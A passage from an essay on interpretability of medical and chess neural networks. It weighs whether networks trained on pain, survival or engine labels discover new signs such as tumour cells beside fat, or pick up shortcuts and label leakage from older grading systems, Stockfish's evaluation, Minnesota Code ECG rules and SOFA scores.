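That last check cannot rule out a network that detects both race and knee disease. In the regression above, the unadjusted gap equals b + cd, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Suppose the network recognises Black patients and adds 2 points to all their scores. Predictions within each group are as good as before, so c does not change, but d rises by 2. If c is 1, the score now accounts for another 2 of the 10.6 points, or 19% of the gap, without measuring any more disease. Such an adjustment would reduce the training error if race can be read from the X-ray,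 because Black patients in the training data reported more pain.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence. Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients from the training set, so the network could not learn that they report more pain. Its score still accounted for roughly 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for just over 40%, or 4.9 times as much as the grade. At least part of the result therefore doesn't depend on a learned link between race and pain, although the network could still have used signs of poverty that were more common among Black patients.

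The researchers conclude that diverse training data helped the network learn signs of disease that matter for underserved patients. But a network that used race as a shortcut would also do better on this measure after training on a diverse set, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would train the network to predict how each patient's pain differs from the average for their racial group. Detecting race and adding a fixed amount to the prediction would then no longer improve accuracy. If the new score still accounted for about 40% of the gap, the shortcut would be an unlikely explanation.

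Pierson and colleagues also fitted a surrogate model, which predicted the network's score from the grade and other standard radiological features with an r² of 0.73. The remaining 27% of the variance might include signs of painful disease that radiologists don't record, but the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used. Unless someone identifies such a sign, radiologists cannot look for it and other researchers cannot test whether it causes pain.

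### Predicting survival from colon cancer slides

Pathologists also grade colon cancers by eye. The T category describes how deeply the tumour has grown into or through the bowel wall, the N category its spread to lymph nodes, and the tumour grade how abnormal the cells look. Patients in the same category can have very different outcomes, so it is hard to decide who needs chemotherapy after surgery.

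Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival directly from slides of the removed tumours. The training slides came from 2,439 patients in Graz, Austria. One network found the tumour on each slide. Another turned small patches of it into lists of features, averaged the lists, and took a weighted sum to give a risk score f. Training maximised

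Π e^f(i) / Σ e^f(j)

where the product runs over patients i who died of the cancer and the sum runs over everyone whom doctors were still following at that time, including patient i. For example, if a patient with a score of 1 dies while two others with scores of 0 are still alive, the factor is e/(e + 2), or about 0.58. Training increases it by raising the score of the patient who died relative to the others. Nobody told the network which features of the tissue to use.

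The researchers tested the network on two further groups from Graz, 1,239 patients treated between 1984 and 2007 and 738 treated between 2008 and 2013. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 and 0.69 at predicting which patients would die of the cancer within five years. Adding the network's output to nine clinical features, including the T and N categories, raised the score by 0.055 and 0.038 over the clinical features alone.

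Wulczyn and colleagues then fitted linear surrogate models to the network's score.

| Features in the surrogate | r², 1984–2007 patients | r², 2008–2013 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nine clinical features | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ten image clusters | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 200 image clusters | 0.73 | 0.80 |

To make the clusters, they used a separate network, trained to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike, to describe 100,000 tumour patches. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorted the patches into 200 groups of similar ones. The surrogate received the percentage of each patient's tumour patches that fell into each group. As with the chess transcoders, the features were named only after they were found. Pathologists described the ten most useful groups in words, without knowing the network's scores or the patients' outcomes.

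The comparison between 18% and 73–80% favours the clusters. They come from the same patches that the network scores, whereas the clinical features include age, sex and lymph node spread, which the tumour slides do not show directly. There are also far more clusters than clinical features. With 738 patients, 200 meaningless features would reach an r² of about 0.27 on average. Wulczyn and colleagues used adjusted r², which corrects for this, so the number of clusters alone cannot explain the result.

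A cluster can also explain the network's score without being a sign of disease. The surrogate linked one of the ten clusters to low risk, but that cluster consisted mainly of out-of-focus regions. Blur does not lower a patient's risk, though it might reflect how a laboratory prepared or scanned the slides. But the same patches mostly showed low-grade tumour, which would justify a low score. The cluster's weight was clearly different from zero only in the 1984–2007 patients.

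### Tumour cells beside fat

The cluster with the strongest link to high risk showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues called it the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. The network gave these patches an average score of 2.76, while the next highest cluster averaged 0.97. Among the known warning signs that pathologists had marked, tumour cells invading small vessels scored highest, with an average of 1.03.

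These patch scores are good evidence that the network uses something in the patches, because each patch contributes separately to the result. As in BagNet, the network averages over patches before a final weighted sum. If a tenth of a tumour's patches changed from a score of 0 to a typical TAF score, the patient's score would rise by about 0.28. Patch scores don't show whether the network responds to the fat, the cells or their arrangement. Researchers could find out by replacing only the fat in the images with other tissue.

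The percentage of TAF patches alone ranked patients nearly as well as the whole network did, with scores of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two test groups, compared with the network's 0.70 and 0.69.

TAF might predict survival only because it is a sign of a higher T category, since colon tumours often reach fat by growing through the muscle of the bowel wall. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore looked only at T3 tumours, which have grown through the muscle but not to the outer surface or into other organs, and found that TAF still predicted survival. This is good evidence against that explanation, but T3 tumours also vary in depth, so comparing tumours that have grown equally far beyond the muscle would be a stricter test.

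People had to be able to recognise TAF before anyone could test it elsewhere. Two pathologists and three other researchers studied 50 example patches and practised on 50 more with feedback. They then classified 200 new patches, half of which the algorithm had labelled as TAF. The pathologists were 87% and 90.5% accurate, and the other three were 90%, 93% and 95.5% accurate. Training in pathology gave no clear advantage, perhaps because the correct answers came from the clustering algorithm, which groups patches by appearance and not by any pathological definition.

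### Pathologists score the feature in Italy

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested TAF without the network. Two pathologists studied the example patches and then examined glass slides from 258 patients in Monza, Italy, under an ordinary microscope. They did not know the patients' outcomes. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare each group's death rate with that of patients without TAF at the same cancer stage.

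| TAF on the slides | Patients | Hazard ratio, any death | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 2.29 |

L'Imperio and colleagues describe the link as quantity-dependent, but only widespread TAF was associated with a higher death rate. The two middle groups are small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in either. In the main planned analysis, which combined "in several places" with "widespread", the hazard ratio was 1.55 for any death (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For death from the cancer it was 1.86, but the interval of 0.95 to 3.62 includes 1, and there were only 36 such deaths. The result for widespread TAF therefore needs confirmation in more patients.

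The pathologists agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90% of cases. Agreement of this kind looks better than it is, because most cases fall into one category and two people will often agree by chance. The usual correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each pathologist calls a fifth of cases widespread, they will agree by chance about 68% of the time, so 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.69. Published values are lower for vessel invasion (0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides) and range from 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding, which pathologists also score by eye. But the two pathologists worked together and had discussed practice cases beforehand, so agreement between different hospitals could well be lower.

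Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) presents this as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The evidence is stronger in one respect than the study that taught grandmasters with AlphaZero's puzzles, because the test in Monza was how long patients lived, whereas the grandmasters' answers were judged against AlphaZero's own moves.

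### A similar feature that pathologists defined themselves

TAF was only partly new. *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes earlier work by Kather and colleagues, who sorted tissue into nine predefined classes and found that fat was one of five associated with poor outcomes. TAF added the position of the tumour cells beside the fat.

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile defined a similar feature called SARIFA. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, touches fat at the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two features. Of 175 published TAF patches, 67% met the definition of SARIFA, including all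 of the 25 most typical. None of the 125 patches without TAF met it.

In most of the remaining third of TAF patches, tumour cells were near fat but not touching it. Among 138 SARIFA-negative tumours, survival was not significantly worse with TAF than without it, which suggests that most of the risk is associated with direct contact. The sample is too small to settle this, and overall survival was somewhat worse with TAF. If contact matters most, the cluster was a useful but imprecise measure, and pathologists improved on it by writing a stricter rule.

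Reitsam and colleagues also looked for a biological explanation. Two genes involved in handling fatty acids, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in samples with TAF, and high activity was associated with worse outcomes. This could mean the cancer feeds on fat. But the measurements mixed all the cells in each sample, and fat cells use these genes heavily, so a sample with more fat will show more activity even if the cancer cells are no different. Measuring gene activity at each location in the tissue would help separate these explanations.

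There is now much more evidence that contact between tumour and fat predicts survival. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined seven groups with a total of 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). The individual studies had adjusted for other risk factors, though not all for the same ones. Reported κ values ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. All the studies were retrospective, and Reitsam was a first or joint first author of three of the six papers behind the analysis. The result supports SARIFA directly, but supports TAF only to the extent that the two overlap.

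Fat is also a predictive feature in other networks. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, Krogue and colleagues used the same clustering approach to predict spread to lymph nodes. Their top cluster showed inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells. This feature is related to SARIFA but not identical, since only 11 of 35 sample patches met the SARIFA definition.

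Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, examined a different survival network in over 4,000 patients from Germany, Australia and the United States. In the 349 patients with complete data, SARIFA, T category and lymph node spread together explained 29.6% of the variance in the network's score, and SARIFA was by far the strongest predictor. Since two networks with different architectures and training patients respond to similar tissue, a peculiarity of the Graz slides is unlikely to explain the response.

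The three features leave about 70% of that network's score unexplained, and some of the remainder may not be about the tumour. In the American data, Black patients were overrepresented in the high-risk group. They may have had more aggressive cancers, or the network may have used a shortcut, as in the knee study. The sample was too small to tell which.

### Testing the unexplained part of a score

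A surrogate's r² depends heavily on which features it includes. The knee surrogate reached 0.73 using features that radiologists had read from the same X-rays, and training had encouraged the network to represent such features. The clinical surrogate for colon cancer reached only 0.18, but it used clinical facts, not all of which were visible on the slides, so its lower r² does not show that the colon network discovered more than the knee network.

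Some of the unexplained variance may be noise from training. Researchers can measure this by retraining the network from different random weights and comparing the two sets of scores. If the scores correlate at 0.8, and each is a shared part plus independent noise, then even a perfect list of features could reach an r² of at most 0.8. Shortcuts are harder to detect because the retrained network is likely to learn them too. Testing at another hospital can expose shortcuts that depend on local scanners or procedures, but not those that work everywhere, such as recognising race.

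| Evidence | Knee network | Colon cancer network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the outcome beyond the older measures | Yes | Yes |
| New visual sign that people can name | None identified | Tumour cells beside fat |
| People can score the sign | No sign to score | Yes, with a κ of 0.69 |
| Sign predicts outcomes at another hospital | No sign to test | Yes, in 258 patients in Monza |
| Biological explanation | None established | Fat metabolism, still uncertain |

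The tests in Monza validated TAF but not the rest of the network's score. The 20–27% that all 200 clusters leave unexplained could still be signal, noise or a shortcut, so a hospital that uses the full score has to validate it separately. Researchers in the Netherlands are doing this for CAPAI, which combines pathologists' findings with an AI score. In interim results from 2025, nearly half of patients were in a low-risk group that had good cancer-specific survival without chemotherapy, according to The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification*.

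The colon cancer method could also help resolve the dispute over the knee network. Researchers could cluster patches of the X-rays, find the clusters that best predict the network's score, and teach radiologists to recognise them. The radiologists would then score new patients' X-rays without being told the patients' race or how much pain they reported. If a sign in the bone or joint predicted pain within each racial group and accounted for much of the gap in pain between groups, that would be strong evidence that the Kellgren-Lawrence grade had missed painful disease.

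## Networks trained on labels that the older system produced

The knee and colon cancer networks learned from patients' pain and survival, so their predictions could differ from the clinical grade. Other networks learned from labels that a hand-engineered system produced. Finding that system's features inside them is much less surprising, because training pushed them towards those features. For several well-studied networks, determining how much the older system influenced the labels requires tracing how the labels were made.

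### What the labels already guarantee

Suppose that an older system computes features z₁ to zₖ from an input x and combines them into a label:

y = g(z₁(x), …, zₖ(x))

A network that accurately predicts the older system's labels has to represent enough information to determine them, but it doesn't have to represent each feature separately. If the label is material plus mobility, the network could represent only the sum.

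Even then, a probe will find part of each feature. Before any final conversion to a probability, a network's output is a weighted sum of its last layer's activations, so a linear probe on that layer can always copy it. Let R be the r² with which the output predicts the label, and let ρ be the correlation between one feature and the label. If the network's errors are unrelated to the feature, the best linear probe for that feature scores

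r² ≥ R × ρ²

If a label is the sum of two independent features with equal variance, ρ² is 0.5 for each feature. If R is 0.9, a probe will score at least 0.45 on both features, even if the network represents neither separately. Researchers can calculate this minimum before training any probe, and it is a fairer baseline than zero.

Diagnostic rules usually apply thresholds, so a network can reproduce their labels while encoding less about the underlying measurement. Suppose a rule flags every recording whose QRS duration exceeds a threshold, and durations are normally distributed. The label alone predicts duration with an r² of 0.64 if the threshold splits the recordings in half, but only 0.22 if the rule flags the longest 5%. If a probe reaches an r² of 0.6 in the second case, the network encodes more about duration than the label requires. That still isn't an independent discovery, because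 measuring duration is the obvious way to classify borderline recordings correctly.

### Where Stockfish's training scores came from

Self-play kept Stockfish's hand-written terms out of the labels for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's own networks have a more complicated history.

Stockfish announced in 2020 that its first network had learned from the evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". Until then the engine had only its hand-written evaluation, so the earliest of these scores must have come from it. The search still changed the label. If f is the hand-written evaluation and s* is the position at the end of the line that the search prefers, the label for a position s is roughly

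y(s) = f(s*)

The label therefore depends on the values of the old terms several moves after the labelled position. Material and pawn structure often change little over those moves, while a threat may disappear, so label leakage should be stronger for terms that change slowly.

From August 2020, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, the engine used the network when material was roughly balanced and still used its hand-written evaluation otherwise. Any training scores that this hybrid produced would have been a mix of both evaluations.

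The main change came in June 2021, when Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish's new network had been trained on Leela's data. The release notes for Stockfish 14 describe a mixture of billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. The notes for Stockfish 16 mention continued use of Leela's data, and those for Stockfish 18 cite over 100 billion positions. For Stockfish 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions.

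| Network | Source of its labels | Route for Stockfish's hand-written terms |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero | Their own games and searches | None |
| First Stockfish networks (2020) | Stockfish's search scores | Direct |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Leela's and Stockfish's scores | Partial |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | Leela's scores | None through the final labels |

The last row needs a qualification, because a network's starting weights can affect what it ends up learning. Sobczyk (2022) explains in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, a guide to the program that trains these networks, that Leela's data give better results when the network has already trained on poorer data, such as Stockfish's scores from shallow searches. If the developers follow this advice, a network can finish training on Leela's scores alone and still retain some of what it learned from the old evaluation.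 The release notes don't specify which networks began this way.

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* probed the network in Stockfish 14.1. That version appeared a few months after Stockfish 14, so its training data probably came from a similar mix of sources. Finding the old terms in this network is therefore weaker evidence of independent discovery than finding them in AlphaZero. However, the terms explained only about half of the variance in the network's scores. If the network had just copied the hand-written evaluation, they would have explained much closer to 100%.

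### A transformer trained on Stockfish's scores

The 270-million-parameter chess transformer is one step further removed. Its developers took ten million human games from Lichess and let Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which gave 15.3 billion scores. They converted these from hundredths of a pawn (centipawns) to a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

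An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, three pawns 75% and ten pawns 97.5%. The transformer learned to predict which of 128 equal bins the percentage falls into.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes Stockfish 16's network as trained on the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics. The transformer would then derive from the hand-written evaluation through two rounds of training. The description fits the networks of 2020 better than the one in version 16, since Stockfish's release notes credit Leela's data. The hand-written terms may still have influenced the later network through starting weights or older scores, but probably much less.

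Some of the transformer's labels must also depend directly on the hand-written evaluation because, according to Next Chess Move, the engine still used it when material had nearly decided the game. Converting the scores to percentages removes most of this influence, since every advantage of ten pawns or more falls into the top four bins.

Label leakage is less of a concern for the concepts that Lomasov and colleagues found in this transformer, because they were not terms in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. But some overlap remains, since that evaluation gave a bonus for a knight on a good outpost.

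### ECG labels from the Minnesota Code

Medical labels can come from the older system much more directly. The China Kadoorie Biobank, a large study of Chinese adults, recorded ECGs from about 25,000 participants with a Mortara device. The device labelled each recording by choosing from 236 statements, such as "atrial fibrillation", according to the Minnesota Code, a set of written rules for classifying ECGs by their measurements. In *ECG Classification and the “Heart Age” Prediction using Machine learning*, Shen (2020) grouped most of the statements into four classes (normal, arrhythmia, ischaemia and hypertrophy) and trained models to predict the classes.

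Shen's networks fell far short of reproducing the rules, although she points out that a neural network could in theory approximate them as closely as desired because they are deterministic. Her best design, trained on 6,728 raw recordings, had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 77% across the four classes. Averaging ten copies raised it to 81%. A network this far from reproducing the rules may not contain all the measurements they use, so researchers who suspect label leakage should check how well the network predicts its labels before assuming that it contains those features.

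Shen also trained a model based on decision trees, using 84 measurements, including blood pressure and age. The model detected hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, mostly from the heights of the Q and T waves, whereas the usual clinical criteria use the R and S waves. Shen suggests that the model may have discovered patterns that doctors had not.

Because the labels came from the device, the model's use of T and Q waves is unlikely to be a medical discovery. Some of the labels came with reasons, and those for hypertrophy refer to R and S waves in particular leads and sometimes to abnormal T waves. The importance of T waves could therefore come from the device's rules. The importance of Q waves is harder to explain, but they might stand in for measurements that the rules do use. The class also included enlarged heart chambers, which have their own criteria. Whatever the explanation,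 the model had learned another way to predict the device's labels. To find a new sign of thickened heart muscle, Shen would have needed labels from a scan that measures the muscle directly.

### Doctors who apply the same rules

Shen tested her networks on two datasets labeled by cardiologists, but this does not fully solve the problem, because cardiologists also apply written criteria. First-degree heart block, for example, means a PR interval longer than 200 milliseconds. Any network that detects it accurately must distinguish long PR intervals from short ones, whether a doctor or a program supplied the label.

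Many datasets also combine cardiologists' labels with those from older systems. The Brazilian CODE dataset comes from the telehealth network whose recordings Zvuloni and colleagues used to compare hand-engineered features with neural networks. Its compilers checked the cardiologists' reports against two automatic systems, one of which assigned Minnesota codes. They accepted a diagnosis when the cardiologist and at least one system agreed, and settled the remaining cases with further rules and manual review. Cardiologists labelled the test recordings separately, so label leakage has little effect on the test scores, though it does affect the features a network learns from the other recordings.

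In intensive care, the current definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, includes an older measure, the SOFA score. The definition requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the score. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. In its original version, a platelet count below 150 thousand per microlitre scores 1 point for clotting, and a count below 100 thousand scores 2. If the platelet count of a patient with a suspected infection falls from 160 thousand to 90 thousand, that fall is enough to meet the definition.

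A network that detects sepsis under this definition has to track platelets and the other components of SOFA, so a probe that finds them confirms only that training worked. But the label for a network that forecasts sepsis several hours ahead depends on future measurements, so a sign that predicts a rise in SOFA before any component has changed would be a real finding. However, the sign could also reflect doctors' behaviour. Researchers usually infer a suspected infection from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and a doctor who is already worried may order other tests first, which the network could use to predict the label.

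### When the answer leaks into a concept's score

Concept bottleneck models have a different problem, which researchers also call leakage. These models first score an input on a list of named concepts and then predict the answer from those scores alone. Anyone can read the scores, and a doctor who disagrees with one can correct it and see how the answer changes. This works only if each score carries information about its own concept and nothing else.

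For a simple example, suppose that surgeons operate on a knee only if it has both bone spurs and a narrow joint gap. Each sign occurs in half of all knees, independently of the other. The model's list contains only bone spurs, but training rewards correct answers as well as correct concepts. It could settle on these scores:

| Bone spurs | Narrow gap | Score for "bone spurs" | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
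| No | No | 0.1 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the score identifies bone spurs perfectly. With a cutoff of 0.75, it also predicts surgery perfectly, whereas a yes-or-no answer about spurs could predict surgery with at most 75% accuracy. Although the score is labeled as a measure of bone spurs, it also passes information about the width of the gap through the bottleneck.

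Correcting the concept scores makes the model's answers worse. If a radiologist replaces every score with the true value, 0 or 1, the model recommends surgery for every knee with spurs, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

Information theory offers a natural measure of this leakage. Write Y for the answer, C for the true concept and Ĉ for the model's score. The leakage is what the score reveals about the answer beyond what the true concept reveals:

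I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, Ĉ)

In the example, half of the knees have spurs, and half of those need surgery, so H(Y | C) is 0.5 bits. The score removes all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

Such quantities are hard to estimate with many concepts and limited data. Makonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested such a measure on artificial data with controlled leakage. It followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. Parisini and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use two scores, one for extra information about the answer and one for extra information about other concepts. These scores predicted well how a model responds to corrections. They also found substantial leakage in models that describe each concept with a list of numbers instead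 of a single number, whatever settings they chose.

In the example, rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the final step stops the scores from carrying information about the joint gap, but it also loses the accuracy that information provided. Adding the gap to the list of concepts would restore the accuracy and make its use explicit, but only someone who already suspected the gap mattered would think to add it. Training the concept scores separately from the answer also helps, though a score can still leak information about the gap if the model's uncertainty about spurs depends on the gap.

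The surrogate models for chess and ECG networks don't have this problem, because a written rule computes their inputs from the board or the voltage trace. A surrogate that used a probe's predictions as inputs could have it.

### Labels of independent origin

The simplest remedy for label leakage is to train on something the older system did not produce, such as a patient's age, a death or the result of a game. Shen trained a network to estimate age from the Chinese recordings, as the Mayo Clinic researchers had done with their own data. Its average error was 5.7 years on people with normal ECGs, compared with 7.9 years for always guessing the mean, and it explained 44% of the variance in age.

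But an older system can affect a network even when it didn't produce the labels, if it was used to choose the training examples. Shen trained this network to predict age using only people whose ECGs the Mortara device had classified as normal under the Minnesota Code. Recordings with very long QRS complexes would rarely have been classified as normal, so the network had little chance to learn how such complexes relate to age. A probe for QRS duration might then score poorly because of this selection.

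The old system can also affect the outcome through people's decisions. Doctors may treat a patient with a high SOFA score more intensively, which changes who dies. Likewise, the result of a game between two copies of Stockfish depends on moves that its evaluation helped to choose. Results from human games on Lichess are more independent of Stockfish, and they already exist for the positions the transformer trained on.

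### Training the same network on both kinds of label

To measure how much the old system's labels contribute, researchers can train one set of networks on them and another on independent labels, with the same architecture and inputs, and run the same probes on both. Suppose a probe for king safety scores 0.30 on an untrained network, 0.35 on one trained on game results and 0.60 on one trained on the old system's scores. Then most of the last network's improvement over the untrained one came from the old system's labels.

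Stockfish's networks suit this experiment well, since the public trainer can produce a strong one in a couple of hours. Its lambda setting already controls the kind of label:

target = λ × engine's score + (1 − λ) × game result

Training uses only the score when λ is 1 and only the result when λ is 0. Both sets of networks would have to start from random weights so that earlier training doesn't affect them. Sobczyk also warns that networks trained in the same way from different random seeds differ measurably in strength, so each set would need several networks.

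By default, the trainer randomly skips some positions in which the engine's score conflicts with the result of the game, because this improves play with some datasets. With λ at 0, the old scores would no longer be the target, but they would still influence which positions the network is trained on. Researchers would have to switch this filter off, because it could spoil the experiment.

Comparing networks after equal training may not be fair either. A game result is a noisy label, because a player can lose from a winning position, so the networks trained on results may learn more slowly. Their lower probe scores could then reflect weaker play instead of independence from the old terms. It would be better to compare networks of equal strength, even if one set needs more training positions to reach it.

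### Cases where the old and new systems disagree

Retraining is often impractical for a large medical network, and outside researchers may not have its training data. They can still check whether the network repeats the old system's mistakes, which is less likely if it learned independently. For example, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation exaggerates attacks on the king, so a network that had only copied it should do the same. Stockfish's network did not do so in the positions that Pálsson and Björnsson examined.

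For ECGs, researchers could collect recordings in which cardiologists overruled the device and count how often the network agrees with the device. Suppose that it agrees in 150 out of 200. The network may have learned the device's rules, or electrical noise in the recordings may have misled both in the same way. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a second network on labels from cardiologists who never saw the device's output and test it on the same recordings. If the second network agrees with the device in 140 of them, label leakage explains very little of the first network's agreement, but if it agrees in only 60, leakage is the likely explanation.

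This test is harder to run for sepsis because a rise in the SOFA score is part of the definition. A doctor who disagrees with the score is therefore disputing the definition, and researchers have no separate diagnosis to compare with the network's prediction.
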